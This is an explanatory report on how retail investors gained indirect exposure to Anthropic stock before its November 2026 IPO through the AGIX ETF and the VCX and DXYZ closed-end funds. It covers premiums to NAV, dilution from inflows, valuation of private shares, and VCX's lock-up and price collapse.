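# Retail investors and Anthropic stock before its 2026 IPO

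## Why retail traders bought funds holding Anthropic in August 2026

Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, was private until November 2026. It was owned by its founders, staff and professional investors, and its shares weren't traded on a stock exchange. Many retail investors (individuals investing their own money) wanted shares before the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In August 2026, those who did not want to wait bought listed funds that already held Anthropic stock, mainly the KraneShares Artificial Intelligence and Technology ETF (AGIX), the Fundrise Innovation Fund (VCX) and Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ). Anyone with a US brokerage account could buy these funds.

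Each fund held Anthropic alongside other companies, so a dollar spent on the fund bought less than a dollar's worth of Anthropic. The amount depended on how much of the fund's portfolio was in Anthropic and how far the fund's market price exceeded the value of that portfolio.

### From the May funding round to the August reports

Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that it had raised $65 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new cash. It put its run-rate revenue, which is current sales scaled up to a full year, above $47 billion. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) said it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. An S-1 is the registration document, with accounts and risk factors, that a US company files before an IPO. Submitting a draft confidentially lets the SEC review it before the public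 can read it. The company had not set a price or a number of shares, and said only that the filing gave it the option of going public.

Eleven days later SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, listed on Nasdaq in the largest IPO on record and closed its first day 19% above its IPO price. In *After SpaceX's $2 trillion debut, investors are eyeing Anthropic and OpenAI*, Gerut (2026) described the fear of missing the next such company as "the most expensive force in the market this summer". Her article opens with a client calling a financial adviser on the day of the listing. The adviser explained that he had bought no SpaceX shares because the company failed the client's own tests on valuation and governance, but the client still asked for ten.

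On 13 August, *Anthropic reportedly plans a $2 trillion IPO in October* (Edwards, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic would list in October at a predicted $2 trillion, slightly more than double its May valuation. Preliminary second-quarter results followed. *Anthropic in ETFs* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) gives revenue of more than $11.5 billion for the quarter, about fourteen times the figure a year earlier, and a run rate above $65 billion by the end of July. On 20 August, Bloomberg reported that the S-1 could become public by the end of the month and that the company expected its offering to match or exceed the size of SpaceX's. According to *Anthropic Reportedly Targets SpaceX's IPO Record* (Smalera, 2026), the same report also gave a net loss of roughly $42 billion for 2025.

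The $2 trillion figure is somewhat suspect because, according to Smalera, it came from six of Anthropic's backers, who stood to gain from a high number. The company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had reportedly avoided committing to any valuation in meetings with investors. Vincent's *Alternative Investing Report* (2026) of 14 August quoted a lower estimate of $1.35 trillion from Notice.co, which estimates the value of private shares. The S-1 became public in late October, and trading began on Thursday 19 November, when the shares closed up 17%, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go*.

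### Who could buy private shares

US securities law restricted who could buy Anthropic stock directly, rather than through a fund, in August 2026. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register the shares it offers unless an exemption applies. Private companies mostly rely on the exemption in the SEC's Regulation D, which lets them raise unlimited sums from "accredited investors". An individual qualifies with an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years ($300,000 together with a spouse), a net worth above $1 million excluding the family home, or certain professional licences. The reasoning is that such people can bear a loss and look after themselves without the disclosure that registration brings. Smalera reported that changes to the definition were on the SEC's agenda in August, but that the agency had released no formal proposal.

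Anthropic (2026) warned in a February notice that its bylaws void any transfer of its stock that its board has not approved, so even a millionaire with a willing seller could end up owning nothing. In *How This AI ETF (AGIX) Was Able To Invest In Anthropic*, Cole Wenner of KraneShares, the firm that runs AGIX, wrote that a buyer most likely needed venture capital access, accredited status or a seat in a funding round. Wenner was selling a fund, but his outline of the obstacles is fair.

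Brokers had been trying to give individuals more access to private shares. Morgan Stanley and Charles Schwab each bought a marketplace for such shares, completing their purchases of EquityZen in January 2026 and Forge in March, respectively. *AI Could Be a Money Pit for Individual Investors*, a guest column in The Information, criticized such efforts, arguing that the existing owners of private AI companies are nearly all professionals with years of knowledge and large profits, and that individuals are last in line for good shares and can move to the front only by paying more than everyone else.

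A listed fund avoids the legal barrier because the fund is the buyer. As an institution, it can take part in a funding round or buy from existing holders, and anyone can legally buy shares in the fund. The column's point about paying more than everybody else still applies, but to only one of the two types of fund that retail investors used.

### ETFs, closed-end funds and the premium

A fund's net asset value (NAV) is the value of its portfolio minus its debts, divided by the number of its shares. Buyers and sellers on the exchange set the shares' market price, which can differ from NAV. The premium is the percentage by which the price exceeds NAV. When the price is below NAV, the fund trades at a discount.

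AGIX is an exchange-traded fund (ETF), so its number of shares changes with demand. When buyers push an ETF's price above NAV, large trading firms give the fund cash or securities in exchange for new shares at NAV, then sell those shares on the exchange at the higher price. Their selling brings the price back down. When the price falls below NAV, they do the reverse. An ETF buyer therefore pays close to the fund's own valuation of its portfolio.

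However, an ETF can hold only a limited amount of private stock, because SEC rules bar it from buying more illiquid assets once they make up 15% of its portfolio. New money also shrinks Anthropic's share of the fund, since the fund receives cash every day but can buy Anthropic shares only when somebody will sell them. Athanasios Psarofagis, an ETF analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, described an earlier case in The Daily Upside's *The Anthropic IPO is Almost Here. What Can Investors Learn from SpaceX?* So many people bought an ETF called XOVR for its SpaceX stake that the stake "basically went down to nothing" as a share of the fund, until its manager bought more.

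VCX and DXYZ are closed-end funds, so investors cannot redeem their shares on demand, and trading firms cannot create new ones when the price rises above NAV. The manager can put most of the portfolio into private companies because it never has to sell them quickly to repay departing investors. But because the supply of shares is fixed, a surge in demand can push the price far above NAV and keep it there.

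VCX traded at an extreme premium days after it listed. Vincent's *Alternative Investing Report* (24 March 2026) reports that the fund closed at $191.81 on 23 March, against a NAV of $18.97 going into the listing. The price was 10.11 times that NAV, a premium of about 911%.

The measure that allows a comparison across funds is look-through exposure, the dollars of Anthropic stock behind each dollar paid for a fund. Let w be Anthropic's share of the fund's assets and p the premium. A fund share with a NAV of N contains wN of Anthropic and costs N(1 + p), so the exposure per dollar is

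w / (1 + p)

With w = 20% and p = 100%, a dollar buys 10 cents of Anthropic. The table applies the formula to that case, to VCX in March, and to an ETF with a 1.9% Anthropic weight, the figure Advisor Perspectives gives for AGIX in August. The VCX calculation uses the 20% weight that Malik (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Paid Users Reportedly Doubled Ahead Of IPO*.

| What one dollar bought | Anthropic | Other assets | Premium |
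|---|---|---|---|
| ETF, w = 1.9%, no premium | 1.9 cents | 98.1 cents | none |
| Closed-end fund, w = 20%, p = 100% | 10 cents | 40 cents | 50 cents |
| VCX on 23 March 2026, w = 20%, p = 911% | 2 cents | 8 cents | 90 cents |

At that price, a dollar spent on VCX bought about as much Anthropic exposure as a dollar spent on the ETF AGIX in August, or about 2 cents' worth, even though Anthropic's weight in VCX was ten times as large. The AGIX buyer's other 98 cents bought stakes in other technology companies, most of them public. For the VCX buyer, 90 cents of the dollar was a premium over the value of the fund's holdings, paid to whoever sold the shares.

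An investor who expected Anthropic to list at $2 trillion might have thought a premium worth paying, since a fund might still be valuing its shares at the $965 billion of the May round. But that rise would not cover the 100% premium in the earlier example of a fund with a fifth of its assets in Anthropic. If Anthropic reaches $2 trillion and the fund's other holdings don't change in value, NAV rises by about 21%, and the price the buyer paid is still about 65% above NAV. Anthropic would have to reach about $5.8 trillion for NAV to match that price. SpaceX's IPO had set a record, but David Shapiro, chief executive of OpenVC, told The Daily Upside around the start of September that people who had bought SpaceX through closed structures at a significant premium were "probably underwater".

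### What is known of the August buying

AGIX is the only fund with a usable flow figure for the month. Pensions & Investments' *AGIX* fact sheet shows a net inflow of $281 million in the month to 1 September, equal to more than a third of the fund's $756 million in total assets on that date. The fund returned 4.33% over the same period.

The fund also had a large inflow before August. Trefis' *KraneShares Artificial Intelligence ETF (AGIX)* reports an inflow of $249 million in the month to 21 June, a period that included both Anthropic's confidential filing and the SpaceX listing. Trefis puts this at 25.5% of the fund's assets, which implies a fund of about $976 million. For both sources to be right, investors would have had to withdraw more than $400 million between late June and the start of August. That is possible, but an error in one of the figures seems more likely. The two inflows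 are still similar in size, which suggests that the August reports sustained existing demand rather than creating it.

The $281 million that investors put into AGIX gave them exposure to only about $5.3 million of Anthropic stock, because Anthropic made up 1.9% of the fund. The inflow also seems to have lowered that weight. Wenner's *AI ETF AGIX* put it at 2.82% on 31 July, about three weeks before the 1.9% figure. If the fund had bought no more Anthropic shares, the inflow would have cut the weight to about 1.7% by 1 September, so the decline is roughly what dilution alone would produce.

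Advisor Perspectives counted at least eight US ETFs that held Anthropic directly. Two of them, the Alger Concentrated Equity ETF (about 2.5%) and the Tema Photonics & Optical ETF (2.3%), had larger weights in the company than AGIX did. However, KraneShares had built AGIX to mix public and private AI companies, and advertised it as a way to invest in Anthropic.

VCX and DXYZ have no equivalent number, because a closed-end fund takes in no money when its shares trade on the exchange. Demand affects their price and trading volume, but volume includes trades between professionals, and no reliable estimate exists of how much of either fund's August trading came from individuals. Vanda Research, which tracks retail purchases across US stocks and funds, is a common source for such estimates, but no August figure from it has been found for any of the three funds.

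The available data on retail investors cover the whole market, so they show nothing definite about funds as small as these. Edwards cites J.P. Morgan's estimate that retail investors bought a net $7.2 billion of US securities in one week around the start of August, mostly through ETFs. A week after his article, International Business Times' *Retail Investors Aren't Done With AI. But They're Suddenly Hedging Their Bets* (2026) reported that individuals had become more cautious than in earlier dips, when they bought aggressively. The two reports are compatible, and they count against the idea of a general retail frenzy in August for anything to do with AI.

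Articles and forum posts suggest what buyers were thinking, but not how many there were. On 10 August, *Mit dieser unbekannten Aktie jetzt bei Anthropic, OpenAI und Co* (Regnat, 2026), in the German investor magazine Börse Online, presented DXYZ to small investors as an unknown stock that offered an indirect way into Anthropic and OpenAI, with considerable risks. Financial Samurai's *How To Invest In Anthropic Before The IPO*, a blog post from around the time of the Bloomberg report, said IPO shares would be hard to get and recommended VCX, which its author owned. According to Insider Monkey's *Retail Investors Are Chasing Anthropic Before an IPO*, a 2 September thread on WallStreetBets, the Reddit forum for speculative trading, asked how retail investors could invest in Anthropic before the IPO and listed DXYZ as one option.

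Another reason to doubt that the AGIX inflow was retail money is that hedge funds may have driven later inflows to similar ETFs. In mid-November, just before the IPO, ETFs with private holdings such as Anthropic took in 30% of all ETF flows over two days, though they accounted for only 0.2% of ETF assets. FitzGerald (2026) reported in *Record Money Is Pouring Into the ETFs That Own Anthropic* that Eric Balchunas of Bloomberg attributed most of these flows to hedge funds. The hedge funds bought an ETF and shorted the public stocks it held by selling borrowed shares. Gains and losses on the public stocks then cancelled out, leaving the hedge funds with a position in Anthropic. They wanted that position because the ETFs valued Anthropic at about $1.07 trillion on average, while the planned IPO pointed to $1.4 trillion, so a buyer at net asset value paid less for the Anthropic shares than the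 IPO valuation implied.

The same opportunity may have existed in August. If a fund still valued Anthropic at $965 billion, the $1.35 trillion estimate would have been 40% higher. With Anthropic at 1.9% of the fund, the potential gain would have been less than one cent per dollar invested. The potential gain was also small in November, and hedge funds bought anyway. Nobody has shown that hedge funds were in AGIX in August, but the inflow figure cannot rule it out.

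### The surge of 21 May

The buying had been much easier to see three months earlier, when DXYZ rose 27% and VCX 18% on Thursday 21 May. In *DXYZ, VCX Stocks Catch IPO Fever*, written for Stocktwits, a social network for traders, Sri (2026) described the episode as retail investors rushing to buy.

Anthropic was only a secondary reason for the buying. SpaceX had publicly filed for its IPO that week, and OpenAI was rumored to be filing confidentially as soon as the next day, though it might not. Anthropic's $965 billion round was still a week away. DXYZ, whose largest holding was SpaceX at 16.2% of assets, rose more than VCX, which held far more Anthropic than SpaceX. On Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, traders gave OpenAI a 92% chance of listing in 2026 and Anthropic 69%.

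The posts Sri quotes are about price charts. One user expected DXYZ, then around $51, to reach $125 or more if it held that level for another day, and another had a target of $350 for VCX, with a possible spike to $400. Neither mentioned what the funds owned or what those holdings were worth. Forum sentiment was also a poor guide to the price. Stocktwits rated sentiment on DXYZ "extremely bullish" with high message volume, but rated VCX "bearish" with low volume even though VCX had just gained 18%.

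May and August are hard to compare because the buying in May showed up as a jump in price and the buying in August as an inflow. The structure of the funds partly explains the difference. Buyers of a closed-end fund bid against each other for existing shares, so on 21 May their money went to the sellers and added nothing to either fund's portfolio. When investors bought AGIX in August, the fund issued new shares at about net asset value, which gave its manager cash to invest, most of it in companies other than Anthropic.

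Traders also had fewer large private companies to chase. SpaceX was public by August, and on the 20th it closed at $134, a dollar below its IPO price. OpenAI had reportedly put off its listing until 2027, which left Anthropic as the only one of the three with a listing apparently weeks away. Funds that had attracted buyers by holding SpaceX had less to offer now that people could buy its shares themselves. Financial Samurai's *VCX vs DXYZ* argued that much of the scarcity DXYZ was selling had "already expired", though the blogger admitted that he owned the rival fund.

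## AGIX: an exchange-traded fund with a small Anthropic holding

AGIX is mainly a fund of large listed technology companies. KraneShares, a New York fund manager, launched it on Nasdaq in July 2024 with Etna Capital Management, an investment firm that had already put money into Anthropic. According to KraneShares's fact sheet (2026), the fund invests at least 80% of its assets in companies from an index of artificial intelligence businesses selected using Etna's formula. The managers choose the private companies themselves. On 28 August 2026, the four largest holdings were Meta, Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, which made up about 15% of the fund in total, according to the data provider Cbonds.

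The fund charges 0.99% a year, or $9.90 on a $1,000 holding. In August, about $19 of that $1,000 was in Anthropic stock, so an investor who wanted only the Anthropic stock was paying roughly half its value in fees each year.

### How the fund acquired its stake

AGIX became a direct shareholder in Anthropic by buying shares in a funding round on 14 February 2025, according to KraneShares' investor Q&A, *AGIX ETF*. Wenner gives Anthropic's valuation in that round as $61.5 billion. Some competitors, such as the Tema Photonics & Optical ETF, held Anthropic through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or partnership that exists to hold one asset and sell interests in it. KraneShares, which has an interest in making the argument, says SPVs add fees and make ownership less clear. Any fees an SPV charges do reduce the investor's return.

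When Wenner (2025) announced the holding in *KraneShares AI ETF AGIX Buys Anthropic Shares*, it made up 4.45% of the fund's assets but was small in dollars. The fund's manager estimated that the position had grown nearly fourfold in eleven months, according to Reuters' *BRIEF-Kraneshares' Public-Private Fund Agix Increases Ownership In Elon Musk-Backed Xai* (2026). It was worth about $4.5 million at the end of January 2026, so the original purchase probably cost little more than $1 million.

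By the start of August the stake was worth between $13 million and $14 million. That estimate multiplies the 2.82% weight Wenner gives for 31 July by the $481 million fund size that the broker SoFi showed a week later. In the table, the row for 20 August to 1 September uses the weight from Advisor Perspectives and the fund size from Pensions & Investments. The November row comes from a holdings list on KraneShares' website, and the December row from a KraneShares list about five weeks later. The dollar values in the two middle rows are approximate because the weights and fund sizes are from slightly different days.

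| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's weight | Fund's assets | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 2.60% | $172 million | $4.5 million |
| 31 July to 7 August | 2.82% | $481 million | $13.6 million |
| 20 August to 1 September | 1.9% | $756 million | $14.4 million |
| Start of November | 2.44% | $701 million | $17.1 million |
| Early December | 6.10% | $368 million | $22.5 million |

Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold between the fund's purchase and the May 2026 funding round. But investors put so much new money into AGIX that by August Anthropic's weight in the fund was less than half the original 4.45%.

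### How trading firms create and redeem shares

The trading firms that create and redeem an ETF's shares are called authorized participants. They are large broker-dealers that have an agreement to deal directly with the fund. Suppose AGIX's NAV is $44 and eager buyers have pushed the market price to $44.50. An authorized participant can then profit as follows:

1. It sells AGIX shares on the exchange at $44.50, before it owns them.
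2. At the same time it buys the public stocks in AGIX's portfolio, so that a rise in their prices before the end of the day won't cost it money.
3. It delivers those stocks to the fund, with cash for anything it can't deliver, and receives a large block of new AGIX shares at that day's NAV, which the fund calculates from prices at 4 p.m. New York time.
4. It passes the new shares to the buyers from the first step and keeps about 50 cents a share. On a block of 50,000 shares that is $25,000 before costs.

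Firms repeat the trade until the remaining gap no longer covers their costs. If the market price falls to $43.50, an authorized participant buys AGIX shares on the exchange, returns a block of them to the fund, and receives stocks and cash worth $44 a share. Retail investors can't redeem shares this way, but they benefit from the competition among the firms that can.

The process appears to have worked. According to the fact sheet, AGIX returned 43.76% by closing price and 43.32% by NAV from launch to the end of January 2026, which implies a premium of about 0.3% at the end of the period.

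Participants couldn't ordinarily use Anthropic stock in this exchange while the company was private, because its board had to approve every transfer. A participant creating new AGIX shares would have to supply cash in place of the Anthropic stock. The fund would then own more cash and the same number of Anthropic shares.

### The 15% limit and dilution

The 15% limit on illiquid assets exists because an ETF has to meet redemptions on any trading day. Under the SEC's Rule 22e-4, which covers mutual funds and most ETFs, an asset is illiquid if the fund doesn't expect to be able to sell it within seven calendar days without significantly moving its price.

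The limit applies at the time of purchase. If redemptions or falling stock prices later push illiquid holdings above 15% of the fund, the fund doesn't have to sell any immediately. But it can't buy more, and its managers must give the board a plan for getting back under the limit.

In the summer of 2026 the rule did not stop AGIX from buying more Anthropic stock. On 31 July, Anthropic and four other private companies made up about 7.1% of the fund, according to the weights Wenner lists. The fund's SpaceX shares, which it could not yet sell freely, probably added about 3%. That left room for roughly $24 million of further private purchases, more than the whole Anthropic stake. By the start of November the fund had put about $15 million into two other private companies, General Intuition and Standard Bots. Either nobody would sell it more Anthropic stock at an acceptable price or the managers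 preferred to diversify.

To calculate how far an inflow dilutes a stake, let the fund have assets A, a stake worth S, and an inflow F. If the fund buys no more of the stock, the stock's weight goes from S / A to

S / (A + F)

An inflow equal to half the fund's assets therefore cuts a 3% weight to 2%, even if the stake keeps its value. Something like this happened in January 2026. Anthropic fell from 4.21% of the portfolio on 2 January, the figure Reuters relayed, to 2.60% on 30 January. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell from 6.60% to 3.36%. The fund's NAV fell by only 2.89% that month, so market losses can't explain the change. If the managers' valuation of Anthropic stayed the same, the fund must have grown by about 60% in four weeks.

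KraneShares also promotes what Wenner calls "layered exposure" to Anthropic through AGIX's shares in Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have all invested in the company. These shares add little exposure because each is only indirectly tied to Anthropic. Amazon was about 3% of the fund in November, so even if Anthropic had made up a tenth of Amazon's value, the indirect holding through Amazon would have been about 0.3% of AGIX.

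### Valuing private shares every day

AGIX has to publish a NAV every trading day. It can use the closing price for a listed stock, but a private company doesn't have one, so a KraneShares committee estimates what the shares are worth. Such committees usually look at the latest funding round, any private sales of the stock, and the prices of similar listed companies. KraneShares acknowledges that its estimates are subjective and may differ materially from what the fund eventually receives for the shares.

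Such estimates can stay the same for weeks. Between the November and December lists, the values of five of the fund's six other private holdings did not change, while the sixth, Ayar Labs, rose by 21%. Microsoft's share price, as implied by the two lists, fell by 14% over the same period.

An outdated estimate moves money between investors because the fund issues and redeems shares at NAV even when NAV is wrong. For example, a fund with $500 million in assets and 10 million shares has a NAV of $50 per share. If it values its Anthropic stake at $12.5 million, or 2.5% of assets, but the stake is really worth twice that, the true value of a share is $51.25.

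New investors now put in $250 million and receive 5 million shares at $50 each. The fund is really worth $762.5 million, or about $50.83 for each of its 15 million shares. The new investors have gained 83 cents a share, while the existing holders' shares have fallen 42 cents from their true value of $51.25. About $4.2 million, a third of the hidden gain, has passed from the existing holders to the new investors.

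If the stake were worth half its reported value, the newcomers would lose about 42 cents a share and the existing holders would gain 21 cents. But when investors redeem shares at too high a NAV, they take out more than those shares are worth, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

The process that keeps an ETF's price near NAV does not protect existing holders here. If traders realize Anthropic is worth more than the fund's estimate, they bid up the ETF, and authorized participants then create more shares at the outdated NAV.

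Hedge funds were exploiting this weakness in November, though AGIX turned out to be a poor target. At the start of the month, it valued its 178,290 Anthropic shares at $95.90 each. Investors who received shares in the IPO paid $83, and the first day's close was $97.17, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *GraniteShares launches AIL and ANS* (2026). Unless KraneShares cut its estimate over the next two weeks, anyone who bought AGIX just before the listing paid about 16% more for each Anthropic share than IPO investors did. Because Anthropic was such a small part of the fund, the difference came to about a third of a percent of the fund's price.

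### What Anthropic did for the fund's price

When Anthropic makes up 2.5% of AGIX, a doubling of Anthropic's value raises the fund's value by 2.5% if the other holdings don't change. A fall of about 2.6% in the other holdings would cancel that gain.

The fund usually moves less than that in a day, but larger falls are fairly common. In the 50 trading days to 7 November 2025, its median daily move was about 1% and it fell by more than 2.5% three times, based on prices in Stock Analysis' *KraneShares Artificial Intelligence & Technology ETF (AGIX)*. ETF Central put the fund's annual volatility at about 28% in October 2026, equivalent to a typical daily move of about 1.8%. On 5 June 2026, AGIX fell by 6.85%, according to Google Finance's *KraneShares Public-Private AI & Technology ETF*. Assuming a 2.5% weight, Anthropic's value would have had to rise nearly fourfold to offset that fall, and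 almost fivefold to offset the fund's 9.19% loss in July.

KraneShares takes a more favorable view of its private holdings, crediting them with 21.69% of the fund's return from launch to the end of February 2026. The fund returned 39.09% over that period, while its index of public stocks returned 30.61%. The difference of 8.48 percentage points is 21.69% of the fund's return, so KraneShares appears to have credited everything the fund earned above its index to the private companies. Those companies included xAI as well as Anthropic, and the gains depended on the manager's own estimates of their value. The fund earned much of this return while Anthropic made up more than 4% of its holdings, about twice the share an August buyer got.

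AGIX closed at $44.70 on 20 August, according to Equibles' *AGIX · KraneShares Trust KraneShares Public-Private AI & Technology ETF*, and was at $44.35 on 1 September. It traded at $43.19 on 23 October, about 3% below the 20 August close. The value of its Anthropic stake rose by roughly a fifth or more between August and the start of November, but investors who bought the fund for that stake were slightly down.

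The evidence for the weeks around the IPO comes from the two holdings lists rather than a share price. Between the two lists, the fund's Anthropic shares rose 31%, from $95.90 to $126, a gain equal to about 0.8% of the fund's assets at the start of November. Nvidia made up 3.77% of the fund at that point, and its implied price fell by about a third, a loss equal to about 1.2% of the fund's assets.

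Investors also withdrew a great deal of money. The fund's assets fell from $701 million to $368 million, and it sold between 41% and 57% of its shares in each of Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and Apple. It kept all its Anthropic shares, so their weight, which the earlier inflows had reduced, rose to 6.10%. The day before Anthropic listed, FitzGerald had written that hedge funds would lose their main reason to own such ETFs once the stock was trading. The withdrawals fit that prediction, though the lists don't show who withdrew. KraneShares had warned in its January fact sheet that one shareholder or a small group held a large part of the fund, and that their redemptions could force it to sell at bad prices.

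The withdrawals also made the 15% limit matter more. In early December the unlisted companies made up 9.74% of the fund, and its restricted SpaceX shares another 3.36%. If the Anthropic shares also count as illiquid because the fund can't yet sell them, the total is 19.2%, and AGIX can't buy into another private company until that figure falls below 15%.

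## VCX: a closed-end fund with about a fifth of its assets in Anthropic

In mid-August 2026 a dollar spent on VCX bought six to nine times as much Anthropic stock as a dollar spent on AGIX. VCX buyers also paid between 32% and 89% more than the fund's portfolio was worth, and by 20 November they had lost at least half their money.

### From an unlisted fund to the New York Stock Exchange

Fundrise, the fund's manager, is a Washington company that has sold real estate and other private investments to individuals online since 2012. It filed for the venture fund with the SEC in 2021 and opened it in July 2022. Customers did not need to be accredited investors. They bought shares from the fund at net asset value (NAV) and could sell them back only when the fund offered to repurchase some.

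The fund gave those early customers roughly what Fundrise had promised. Garfinkle (2024) reported that it owned 218,000 Anthropic shares by February 2024. AGIX first bought Anthropic shares a year later. By early 2026 the Fundrise fund had more than 100,000 investors.

The fund listed on 19 March 2026 through a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading and the company sells no new ones. It raised no money that day, and the number of shares stayed at about 35.8 million.

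Fundrise had also asked shareholders to approve a higher management fee as part of the conversion. According to Finder's *How to Buy Fundrise Innovation Fund (VCX) Shares*, 62% voted in favor, short of the two-thirds required, so the fee stayed at 1.85% of net assets a year. Other costs brought the total to 3.00% in the year to March 2025, before deferred tax.

VCX charges a higher fee than AGIX but holds more Anthropic stock per dollar invested. At the closing price on 12 August, $1,000 of VCX contained about $152 of Anthropic stock and cost about $12.60 a year in management fees, or 8% of the Anthropic holding. AGIX's annual fee was about half the value of its Anthropic holding.

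### The portfolio and the missing third of the Anthropic stake

Fundrise (2026) announced the listing with a table of the fund's main holdings on 15 February. Anthropic was the largest at 21%, followed by the data software company Databricks (18%), OpenAI (10%), the weapons maker Anduril (7%), and Ramp and SpaceX (5% each).

Those percentages leave out the fund's cash and bonds. Financial Samurai (2026), a site that Fundrise sponsors, calculated from the filings that Anthropic was 20.7% of the startup holdings but only about 16.5% of net assets. The startup holdings exclude roughly $136 million in cash, Treasury funds, data center bonds and a promissory note. NAV includes those assets, so the lower weight is the right one for measuring exposure. At that weight, a dollar of VCX on 23 March contained about 1.6 cents of Anthropic instead of 2.

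VCX holds its Anthropic stake through SPVs. None of the 50 largest holdings in the 31 March portfolio that Equibles reproduces has Anthropic in its name. VCX's holdings in three vehicles, SaxeCap Advisors VIII, HOF Capital AG Follow On and HOF Capital AP Growth, add up to $112 million. That matches the value of the Anthropic position, so these vehicles probably hold the Anthropic stake.

By 30 June the fund no longer held one of the three. Financial Samurai estimates that this holding contained about 139,000 Anthropic shares, close to a third of the total, and that it left the fund at its old value of about $258 a share. The fund then marked its remaining Anthropic shares up to $589 each to reflect the May funding round. If it had kept the shares that left, its NAV at the end of June would have been $22.99 instead of $21.70.

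The portfolio filing gives neither the proceeds nor a reason. The SPV may have reached the end of its life. Fundrise may also have wanted a smaller position, since its chief executive, Ben Miller, had told the blog's author that 20% was a comfortable upper limit for one company. In its mid-year letter, Fundrise (2026) told customers that it might "take some chips off the table", though it didn't connect the remark to Anthropic. The fund didn't have to sell to pay for redemptions, because it had none.

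It also became harder to tell which companies the fund held. The fund invested $64.3 million between April and June, about $54.3 million of it in vehicles whose names do not identify the underlying company. The share of net assets in such vehicles doubled in one quarter, to about 22%.

Even after the disposal, Anthropic's weight rose to 22.35% of net assets on 30 June, or $4.85 of the $21.70 NAV per share. The public learned this only on 28 August. Since its listing, VCX has calculated its NAV only at the end of each quarter and disclosed it about two months later. In mid-August, the latest NAV available to buyers was the 31 March figure of $18.97.

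### Price against NAV

Renaissance Capital's *Fundrise Innovation Fund* lists a first-day gain of 143.7% from a listing price of $31.25, which implies a close of about $76. The shares reached $575 within a week. The table compares the main prices with the NAV at the nearest quarter end, except for the November row, which has to use the June NAV.

| Date in 2026 | Price | NAV | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
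| 19 March, listing price | $31.25 | $18.97 | 65% |
| 19 March, close | about $76 | $18.97 | 301% |
| 25 March, peak during the day | $575.00 | $18.97 | 2,931% |
| 26 March, close | $262.00 | $18.97 | 1,281% |
| 14 May, close | $218.99 | $18.97 | 1,054% |
| 2 July, close | $77.56 | $21.70 | 257% |
| 12 August, close | $31.89 | $21.70 | 47% |
| 14 August, low during the day | $28.71 | $21.70 | 32% |
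| 17 August, close | $41.00 | $21.70 | 89% |
| 20 November | $14.30 | $21.70 | −34% |

The shares first fell sharply on 26 March, when the short seller Citron Research announced that it was betting against the fund and called the case "simple math". They were down by nearly half at one point and closed 31% lower according to Bloomberg Law's *Fund With Stakes in Anthropic, SpaceX Plunges After Short Report* (2026). The price was still almost 14 times NAV that evening and above 11 times NAV in mid-May.

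Most of the premium disappeared in June and July. FinancialContent's *Fundrise Innovation Fund, LLC Common Shares of Limited Liability Company* shows a close of $77.56 on 2 July, down 11.3% on the day and 59.7% over a month, so the shares must have traded at around $192 in early June. By 12 August they had fallen more than 80% from that price. The fund's NAV rose over the same months.

### Why the premium formed and collapsed

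When VCX listed, existing shareholders agreed to a six-month lock-up. The listing created no new shares, so buyers competed for the few that the lock-up did not cover. Trading was thin, so small sums moved the price a long way. On 2 July the reported volume was 156,057 shares, worth about $13 million, and the fund's market value fell by more than $350 million.

VCX had no authorized participants to create new shares, so a trader who thought the price absurd could only sell borrowed shares and wait for the price to fall. Shares to borrow are scarce when most holders are locked up, and the price could rise further before it fell. Someone who sold VCX short at the close on 23 March, at ten times NAV, faced a loss of twice the original position at the peak two days later.

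Research on closed-end funds explains much of this. *Costly Arbitrage* (Pontiff, 1996) found that prices stray further from NAV when a fund's portfolio is hard to replicate and its dividends are small. VCX is an extreme case on both counts, since traders couldn't buy its private holdings themselves and it pays no regular dividend.

*Investor Sentiment and the Closed-End Fund Puzzle* (Lee, Shleifer and Thaler, 1991) reported that new US closed-end funds typically started at a premium of nearly 10%, mostly because the first investors paid the costs of the offering, and moved to an average discount of more than 10% within 120 trading days. It argued that the mood of individual investors, who own most of these funds, drives changes in the premiums and discounts. Discounts on different funds tended to move together, and they narrowed when small companies' shares, which individuals also favor,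 did well. Because that mood is unpredictable, owning the fund is riskier than owning its portfolio, so buyers on average want a lower price.

VCX followed the same course on a much larger scale and somewhat more slowly. It still traded at a premium of around 60% in early September, after about 120 trading days. Fundrise had warned in the small print of *The public ticker for private tech* that closed-end funds "frequently trade at a discount".

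#### The end of the lock-up

Fundrise's own funds added to the supply of VCX shares by selling before ordinary holders could. In April its main real estate fund, which also belongs to Fundrise customers, filed notices to sell VCX shares, and Equibles lists one for 1,347,965 shares, nearly 4% of the total. The newsletter writer Jorge (2026), in *Fundrise's own funds sold $45M of VCX. Retail unlocks Thursday*, found that an entity at Fundrise's headquarters sold another 559,976 shares in June and July at an average of $80.73. The sales were legal and Fundrise disclosed them, but a Fundrise vehicle got more than twice the price that Fundrise's locked-up customers could hope for once they were free to sell.

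Citron warned in its March report that when the lock-up ended, 100,000 investors would all be "looking at the same exit at the same time" (quoted by Webull). On 24 July, Fundrise moved the end of the lock-up from 14 September to 13 August, saying the lock-up had served its main purpose of supporting "orderly price discovery" (Fundrise, 2026).

The extra shares did reach the market, and about 3.86 million changed hands on Friday 14 August, 2.7 times the previous record. The price fell as low as $28.71 that day, but on Monday it closed at $41.00, 29% above its level before the lock-up ended. In *We said a supply wall was coming. It came*, Jorge (2026) acknowledged predicting the selling correctly but the price wrongly, and declined to pick an explanation.

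A likely explanation is that traders had known about the date for months and sold beforehand. Short sellers who had bet on the event then had to buy shares to close their positions, and could find them more easily than before. Some of the new supply may also have arrived late, since Financial Samurai's author received his shares only on 17 August. The lock-up may still have mattered, since the premium had been above 1,000% while most holders couldn't sell and never came near that level again.

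#### New shares at a premium

On 9 September, with the price in the mid-$30s, Fundrise announced an at-the-market offering of up to $1 billion, more than the fund's net assets. This gave it another way to add supply, by selling new shares on the exchange a few at a time. The fund could not sell them for less than NAV plus commission.

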